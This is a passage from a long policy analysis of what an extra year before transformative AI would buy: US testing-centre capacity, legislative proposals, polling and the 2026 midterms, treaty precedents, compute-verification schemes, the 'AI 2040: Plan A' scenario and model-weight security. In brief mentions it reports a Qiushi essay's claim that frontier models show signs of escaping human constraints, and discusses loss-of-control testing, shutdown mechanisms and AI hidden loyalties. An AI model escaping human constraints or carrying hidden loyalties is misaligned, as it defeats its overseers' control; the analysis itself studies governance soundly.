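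More money could reverse some of this. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Khan estimates that a broader draft from two members of Congress implies a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times the current one.

That money is unlikely to produce ten times the testing within a year of arriving. Running tests on a finished model takes fairly little computing power, so Khan thinks the scarce inputs are experts and secure computing facilities. Special hiring rules would let the centre recruit faster, but they wouldn't close the pay gap with AI companies, some of which offer many times a government salary. Staff also need security clearances before they can use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks, and other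 agencies need a channel for sending it.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

A government can require AI models to be tested and still be unable to act on the results. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress first build up the US centre and then require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

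Khan calls this the central weakness of the plan, because the test would matter least when the centre was most overworked. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency tests 60% of dangerous models before the deadline, that a test reveals the danger half the time, and that companies hold back the model after 30% of such findings. The agency then stops

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%

of dangerous releases. With enough staff to test every model on time, it would stop 15%. With its original staff and a power to block releases, which it always used after a bad result, it would stop 30%. With both, it would stop 50%. The combined gain is 41 percentage points, while the two separate gains add up to only 27. Staff and powers are largely complements, which means that both must work for a good outcome. A year that adds only one of them may look disappointing until the other arrives.

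The share of models tested on time can also fall without any cuts. An agency that can test twelve models a year covers all of them when companies release twelve, but only 60% when they release twenty, so it has to grow to keep testing the same share.

OpenAI's proposal has a reasonable motive, because a government that can block any release could favour some companies or suppress a model for political reasons. Under the proposal, companies would have to publish the centre's findings and explain how they responded, and they would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most risks. It is much less reassuring for a catastrophe that no court could undo, and Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

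A test before public release also comes late if a company has already been using the model internally for months to speed up its own research. OpenAI proposes covering such use with periodic assessments by certified outside organisations. Khan objects that there are hardly any qualified assessors, and suggests that government staff could do the assessments, since there are only about five leading developers.

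OpenAI also wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the centre had working tests, SB 53 could lose its force with no functional replacement. The country might then have less regulation for several years, despite having a stronger law on paper.

Amodei proposes much tougher rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would cover. He wants qualified third parties to carry out mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. That would give the government the power it lacks, but testers would still need a test for each danger,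 and Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself.

The US government has already shown that it can stop a model without any such law. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, and two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners using one of these models, Claude Fable 5, chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

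After that episode, few companies are likely to treat a request for voluntary testing as optional. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the August framework is voluntary in name only. But in mid-2026 the government was better at stopping models than at judging which ones to stop. A company facing an unpublished standard and the threat of a sudden ban can't easily tell what would make its model acceptable.

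### Preparing before the danger is clear

Amodei worries that the government's early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI. He gives no calculation, and the lag depends on what counts as a response. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The executive order followed in June and the voluntary tests in August, so the government took about four months to produce a secret arrangement for one type of risk. No binding law covered all four of Amodei's dangers by then, and Congress often takes several years to act, so "at least a year" looks conservative for that kind of response.

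The same delay also matters more as AI progress speeds up. If progress is now about twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a law that arrives a year late is behind by as much progress as used to take two years.

Some of the lag was deliberate. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping the information they produced would help legislators write better rules later. This position suits a company that would otherwise have faced stricter rules sooner, but the argument has some historical support.

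Winter and Bullock give several examples. In 1992 Congress regulated home audio recording just before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another to change the threshold. The EU AI Act has a milder version of the problem, because its duties are tied to models instead of the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

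These cases suggest that an extra year can help legislators improve a rule as well as finish it. Legislators who wait learn more about what they are regulating, but they risk having nothing in place if the danger arrives first.

Winter and Bullock try to avoid this choice. They think transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what rules it will require, and that building the capacity to govern it will take years. They therefore argue that governments should hold off on most restrictions while spending heavily on whatever would be useful under many different rules. If officials wait until the danger is unmistakable to recruit experts and set up secure testing, it will probably be too late for a measured response. Governments might do nothing, or panic and impose harsh, badly designed rules.

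Winter and Bullock's list includes expert staff, reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing and better security at AI companies. Someone who has spent two years testing models for hacking ability is still useful after Congress changes the definition of a frontier model, and so is a secure channel through which companies send the government their test results. They also want agencies to set thresholds that they can update, and legislators to pass rules that take effect only when a specified danger appears.

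Such capacity can still disappear when politics changes, so a year of preparation keeps its value only if later governments maintain what was built. The Biden administration proposed making developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Officials abandoned it after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The voluntary testing agreements from 2024 survived the change of government, but the centre that runs them has since lost leaders and staff.

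Critics also fear that a government with more capacity will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting duties and expert staff give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise them. That is fair, but it also means their programme would not by itself let anyone stop a dangerous release. Legislators would have to add that power, either when the danger appears or in advance through a rule with a trigger. A trigger needs a reliable measurement, and as Khan points out, nobody yet knows how to measure some dangers.

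Even so, starting early can save more time than a short delay to AI would provide. Suppose Congress needs two years to pass a testing law, and an agency needs three years to hire staff and develop the tests. The testing system would be ready in five years if the agency waits for the law, but in three if it starts now. If transformative AI is two years away, a one-year delay would give an agency that starts now just enough time, while one that waits for the law would still finish two years too late.

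## Does public understanding of AI grow with time, and does it change policy?

Congress would probably pass an AI testing law sooner if voters demanded one, so an extra year might help by giving the public time to understand AI. But different kinds of understanding need not grow together. People may have heard of AI, or use it every day, without knowing accurately what it does or how it could go wrong. They may also worry about it a great deal without letting it affect their vote. Polls mostly measure worry, which is widespread in the United States, though most of the increase came suddenly in 2023. There is little sign that knowledge has grown with it, and the worry has led to little federal law so far.

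### One jump in 2023

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked much the same question six times since November 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest round, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

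| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among all adults rose by 15 points in a little over four and a half years. Going by the survey dates in Pew Research Center (2026), 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the start of August 2023, and concern has not risen in the nearly three years since. At the average rate of 3.2 points a year, it would have risen by about 2 points in the first period and about 9 in the second. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that can't explain the 14-point jump, because the wording was identical in both of those rounds.

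Concern had barely moved in the December 2022 survey, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It grew over the next eight months, while millions of people tried the chatbot, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4, and well-known researchers warned in public that AI might cause human extinction. Pew's figures can't show which of these mattered most. To find out, a pollster would have to interview people just before and just after each event, or compare people who had heard of it with similar people who had not. Our World in Data (2026) counts two YouGov surveys among the few sources that show such trends, but they are repeated only twice a year, and several major models can come out in six months.

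Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by 8 points a year since 2024 among adults under 30. The figures for single age groups are less precise, but the rise among the young looks more like a steady trend than a reaction to one event. Expectations about jobs may be part of the reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while the share among all adults rose from 64% to 71%.

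Neither time nor technical progress reliably makes people more worried about AI. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. AI advanced quickly throughout this period, including while attitudes were improving.

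### Where opinion stood in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Of these, 64% said it was too fast and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seven months earlier, 63% had told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

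Those two results match less well than they appear to. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's survey, compared with about 65% in AP-NORC's. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in May. These differences between pollsters are larger than the change expected in a typical year, so only a repeated question from the same pollster can show growth.

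Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Even mildly worried respondents could choose "somewhat". The poll followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, yet the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, compared with 55% in March. Either the warnings had little effect on that opinion, or something else offset their effect.

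The direction of American opinion on AI is much clearer than any single survey number. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected participants and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, concerned people outnumber excited ones by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. But 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle option, and a poll without one will make the public look more divided.

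### Worry is not knowledge

These survey questions don't test what people know about AI. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that surveys of the general public avoid technical topics and terms such as "algorithmic bias". Even so, around a fifth of people answer that they are not sure on some questions about AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the survey literature, finds that awareness and use of AI have risen steadily, though unevenly across the population. Neither is a good measure of knowledge, since people can use a chatbot every day without learning that its developers cannot fully control it.

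The indirect signs of growing knowledge are weak. When Pew asked what AI would do to jobs, 16% were unsure in 2024 and 14% in 2026. Using AI does seem to help people form an opinion about it, though not necessarily an accurate one. In early 2026, 23% of people who never used AI could not say whether it would be good or bad for the country, compared with 5% of heavy users, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*.

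It also isn't clear whether more experience with AI would make people more or less negative about it. In the Annenberg survey, 34% of heavy users expected a negative effect, compared with 46% of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who like it may use it more. Gallup's results count against the first explanation, because familiarity and negative views have risen together in every age group.

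The public's worries also differ from those of many alignment researchers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A legislator who followed public opinion closely might start with fraud, weapons and lost jobs. Testing and reporting rules can also cover loss of control, but only if someone who understands the problem writes that into them.

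### From opinion to law

Lack of public support is no longer the main obstacle to regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so another year could raise that figure by at most 14 points. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults considered competition with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human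 control.

Strong public support for regulating AI does not automatically become policy. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Congress then almost unanimously rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describes the order as delivering a key industry priority. Public opinion may have helped defeat the proposal, but it did not stop Trump from pursuing much the same aim without Congress.

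The November 2026 midterms let voters act more directly. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised to make data centres pay more tax, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed joined a push for regulation and public ownership of AI, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*. Most of these promises concerned harms that voters could already see.

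Both sides of the argument over regulation had also organised by then. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend at least $125 million on candidates who favoured lighter rules. It is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it stays independent of candidates. A network called Public First pledged $50 million to supporters of regulation in either party, according to Blaze News. Its advocacy arm pressed candidates to say where they stood, to make AI a standard campaign topic, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

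The two networks clashed most visibly over a House seat in Manhattan. Industry-backed groups spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had led efforts to pass stricter AI safety rules. Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics* called the contest a proxy battle between OpenAI and Anthropic.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly across the country and the pro-safety groups did well. It adds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and in a landslide it is hard to tell whether a campaign group helped its candidates or picked ones who would have won anyway. The results therefore don't show that industry money is harmless, and a legislator who fears becoming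 the next target may drop a bill long before any election.

AP-NORC's poll suggests one reason AI was the deciding issue in so few races. In it, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. A voter who wanted stricter rules had no obvious reason to switch parties, especially when candidates on both sides promised to protect workers and children.

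### Will the parties drift apart?

More time also allows AI to become a partisan issue, which would make any law harder to pass and easier for the next government to repeal. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, and in June 2026 the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

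The partisan gap is wider on other questions. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. That month, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But when YouGov asked about pace a few months earlier, the figures were 71% for Democrats and 66% for Republicans, so the size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

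Much of the change may have come from the change of president, since Republicans worried more under Biden and Democrats worry more under Trump. The two parties had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since turned against them while Republicans have warmed to them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trust in regulators also shifted. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) found the parties far apart in their trust in the United States to regulate AI. By February 2026, Democrats had become the more sceptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it, the parties could swap places again after the next presidential election.

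So far, Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how worried to be about AI and whom to trust than about whether to regulate it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Morgan Lewis' *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) listed the testing of AI models and decisions about deploying frontier models among both parties' concerns.

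The value of an extra year will therefore depend partly on the electoral calendar. Public concern had jumped by August 2023, but the Congress elected after AI became a prominent campaign issue takes office only in January 2027, more than three years later. WilmerHale expects that Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, the new Congress will have had less than a year to act. A delay until the end of 2028 would double that time under the same president. A delay into 2029 would extend into a new president's term, and that president might be either more or less willing than Trump to sign such a law.

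## What can a year add to international coordination on AI?

Even the strictest American law would leave Chinese companies free to keep developing AI, and American politicians often give this as a reason for not passing one. An agreement between governments could remove that reason, but leaders would have to believe that the danger is real and that their rivals believe it too. Officials on each side would need regular contact. The governments would also have to agree on limits, find a way to check compliance, and decide beforehand what happens when someone breaks them. An extra year could help a good deal with checking compliance, which is largely an engineering problem, but it is much less certain to change what leaders believe.

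### How long treaties have taken

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests, except underground) | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy the ozone layer) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
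| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Almost 33 years so far |

The Montreal Protocol looks fast partly because its formal talks followed years of groundwork. Countries had started negotiating a general convention on the ozone layer in 1982 and signed it in 1985, the year British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits shortly before talks on the protocol began. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and it could take effect once 11 countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

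Negotiators finished the text of the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty in under three years, which is quick for arms control. But the treaty can't enter into force until all 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors ratify it, so any one of them can block it. India never signed, and the United States and China signed but never ratified. A treaty can apparently do some good even without entering into force. Supporters of this one built most of its worldwide monitoring network, and in the 25 years after 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons.

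Talks on the earlier test ban stalled over underground explosions, because the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspections to satisfy the United States and Britain. After the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments left out underground tests, banned only the tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory, and settled the text in ten days in July 1963. The INF Treaty did require inspections, and Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that new ways of checking on missiles helped make it possible.

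The treaties that took effect did not depend on a long list of ratifications, and they covered things that other countries could monitor or that industry could replace. But four treaties can't support much of a forecast for AI. All four reached a final text, whereas the ban on producing material for nuclear weapons that countries agreed to negotiate in 1995 still has no treaty. The starting dates are also somewhat arbitrary, since the Montreal Protocol took seven years if counted from 1982, instead of two. Governments also expect enormous economic and military gains from AI, while most people could give up ozone-destroying chemicals without noticing.

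If a fast treaty takes two years and transformative AI could arrive in about that time, an ordinary treaty started from scratch will probably come too late. The American and Chinese presidents could instead announce matching limits that take effect immediately and leave the treaty for later. That would avoid the wait for ratification, but each country would still need a way to check that the other was keeping to the limits.

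### Where coordination stood at the end of 2026

World leaders are already talking about AI. During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 of them raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Binding commitments are much rarer. On 9 November President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers who signed promised to disclose the known risks of their models, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut a model down, even during training. Governments and companies also promised to develop common evaluation methods and to warn each other of serious incidents. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies,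 while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies.

The declaration has no deadlines and, as Stanciuc points out, no shared limits on risk. The signatories promised to explore whether governments need a new mechanism for reporting incidents, but not to create one. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. Three years earlier, both countries were among the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which was much vaguer.

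Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The deadline isn't absurd, since the Montreal negotiators wrote their protocol in nine months, but they had a convention to build on. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. The major powers have not yet accepted any text that sets out those baselines. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to keep pressing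 governments to act.

On the day of the Paris Call, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to a different forum, the G20, when it holds the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" in a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes agreement harder to reach but more valuable.

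Concern about AI seems to be growing in China. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it weakens the case that Beijing would never take the subject seriously.

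The US government has moved less. In September President Trump had a group of AI executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The United States does have a dialogue with China on AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

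### How governments could check on each other

Guterres warned in September that pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Most verification proposals focus on chips, because governments can count and inspect physical objects more easily than data or algorithms.

Each government would first declare its large data centres and the chips in them, and the others would check the declaration against chipmakers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and their own intelligence. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres big enough to declare, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Inspectors would then visit the sites to count the chips, examine the wiring and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

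The hard part is finding out what the chips are doing without stealing the company's secrets. Harack and colleagues describe one method:

1. A device on the data centre's network records the traffic between chips and produces a short code from it. The code reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later receives the data can use it to check that they are the same.
2. The company sends the actual data, including the program it ran, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and secured.
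3. Computers there check the data against the code, test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the result.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes power meters and other sensors, which can show whether the chips did more work than the company declared. Inspectors must also look for undeclared data centres, because even perfect monitoring of the known ones would miss a forbidden training run elsewhere. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can help find them.

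How long all this would take depends on which part one means. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one of the shorter estimates for the monitoring technology:

| What governments would need | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues); one to two years (Astral Codex Ten) |
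| New security features inside the chips | Several years (Harack and colleagues) |
| A complete system for verifying rules on data-centre computing | Not possible in 2025; possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The shorter estimates cover equipment, and the longest covers a working system. They also assume that people work hard on the problem, which has only partly happened. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the state of the field in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware company, was building a pilot on a single rack of AI chips, which is much less than verifying a data centre that a hostile government controls. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a testbed that a government-funded team was trying to defeat. On 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such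 work. Amodo would benefit from that support, but its account of the pilots is fairly modest.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. The equipment could also work with existing chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would in principle need only off-the-shelf parts, if guards and inspectors keep the site physically secure.

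Governments also need practice in responding to alarms. If 500 data centres each have a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors will face about 60 a year even if nobody cheats. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if one side treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. The two sides need a procedure that starts with limited questions, moves on to more intrusive inspections and reliably determines whether the cause was error or malice. They can draft it in a week, but they would have to run the equipment for months to find out how often honest operators set off the alarms. An extra year would be very useful for this testing, which can start before anyone signs a treaty.

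### What Plan A would do with a decade

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the fullest account of what a long delay would be for. It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. China agrees partly because it shares some of the American fears, and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

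Alignment research and the rest of the plan run side by side:

| Period | Agreements and institutions | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| From the late 2020s | The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit | Companies open their research to outsiders, who can look for flaws in it |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same pace, and other countries join | Researchers work with each new level of AI before the next arrives |
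| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts, and governments pay citizens a dividend as jobs disappear | Vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres |
| Around 2040 | Governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons | Research is far enough along to build superintelligence |

Most of the decade goes to alignment research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that ten years probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. Setting up the agreement takes much less time, perhaps the first few years, but the remaining years depend on the agreement. A year that lets governments finish their monitoring equipment might therefore be worth several later years.

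Some measures have benefits both for alignment research and beyond it. Open research helps outsiders find flaws in a company's methods, lets the other country see that nobody is racing in secret, and makes it harder for whoever controls the AI to give it hidden loyalties. Anyone who counts the benefits of Plan A has to decide how much of the value of open research to credit to alignment research.

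The decade of delay also can't be extended indefinitely, because agreements weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the text of Plan A, points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. The plan also assumes that a cheating government could hide about 1.5% of its chips, enough to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous AI in an ordinary university laboratory, inspecting large data centres will no longer be enough.

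A failed agreement could leave the world worse off than before. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the race resumed years later, developers might have ten or a hundred times as much and progress correspondingly faster. To prevent this, Plan A proposes that governments destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. But a government might not be willing to destroy its most valuable industrial assets in the middle of a crisis.

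A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argues that even this leaves too much to chance. If researchers remain free to publish, someone may discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, so the commenter would make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge. Another participant replied that if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The disagreement is partly about how much progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If most of it does, as a third commenter thought, limits on data centres would delay transformative AI by many years.

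Plan A includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one commenter described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. A co-author suggested that this time might also bring better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, and a shift in the burden of proof towards those who want to build superintelligence. All of these would count as non-research preparation. The co-author did not estimate how quickly any of these would develop, and thought the world might also become worse prepared in some respects.

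### Political will

Plan A's own team estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. The main reason for doubt is political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring doesn't give either country a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders, technology and relative power change. Each side would still have to trust the other's declarations, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. Friedman adds that, according to the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring is either not started or not on track.

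A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. The plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can end only by dealing with China. Extra years alone may not change their views.

All of this seems right, and Harack and colleagues concede that their timetable requires political will. But political will can appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. The missile crisis had created the political will for the test ban talks that took ten days in July 1963, but the negotiators also had five years of earlier talks to build on and knew which tests they could detect.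 Researchers have done some similar preparation for AI by drafting the full text of a treaty that would prohibit superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

How much an extra year helps depends partly on when preparation starts. Suppose a working agreement takes three years. The first two go into monitoring equipment and draft rules, which people can start on now, and the third requires willing governments. Suppose also that each year brings a 10% chance of a shock that makes Washington and Beijing willing to make a deal. If transformative AI is two years away, there isn't enough time for an agreement. If it is three years away and preparation starts now, a shock at any time in the first two years leaves enough time, so the chance of an agreement is 19%. If everyone waits for the shock before starting, the chance is still zero. With four years left, the chance is 27% with early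 preparation and 10% without it.

If the chance of a shock is zero, all of these figures are zero too, which is Friedman's objection. But that chance may depend on preparation. Harack and colleagues point out that governments often can't make deals they would otherwise want because they can't detect cheating. Some leaders who now dismiss an agreement with China as naive might reconsider if they saw the monitoring equipment catch a violation in a test.

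## How much chip and model security can be built in a year?

Governments would need to track AI chips to enforce an agreement, but they can start tracking them before there is one. The United States already restricts which chips China may buy, and its officials need to know where exported chips end up. AI companies have their own reason to protect their models, since a rival that steals a finished model saves most of the time and money spent developing it.

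A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Chips are harder to copy, but smugglers can move them across borders and foreign customers can rent them remotely. A year is probably enough to start checking the location of many recent chips, but it is too short to protect weights from a determined government or to get new security hardware into most of the world's AI chips.

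### Protecting the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
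| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

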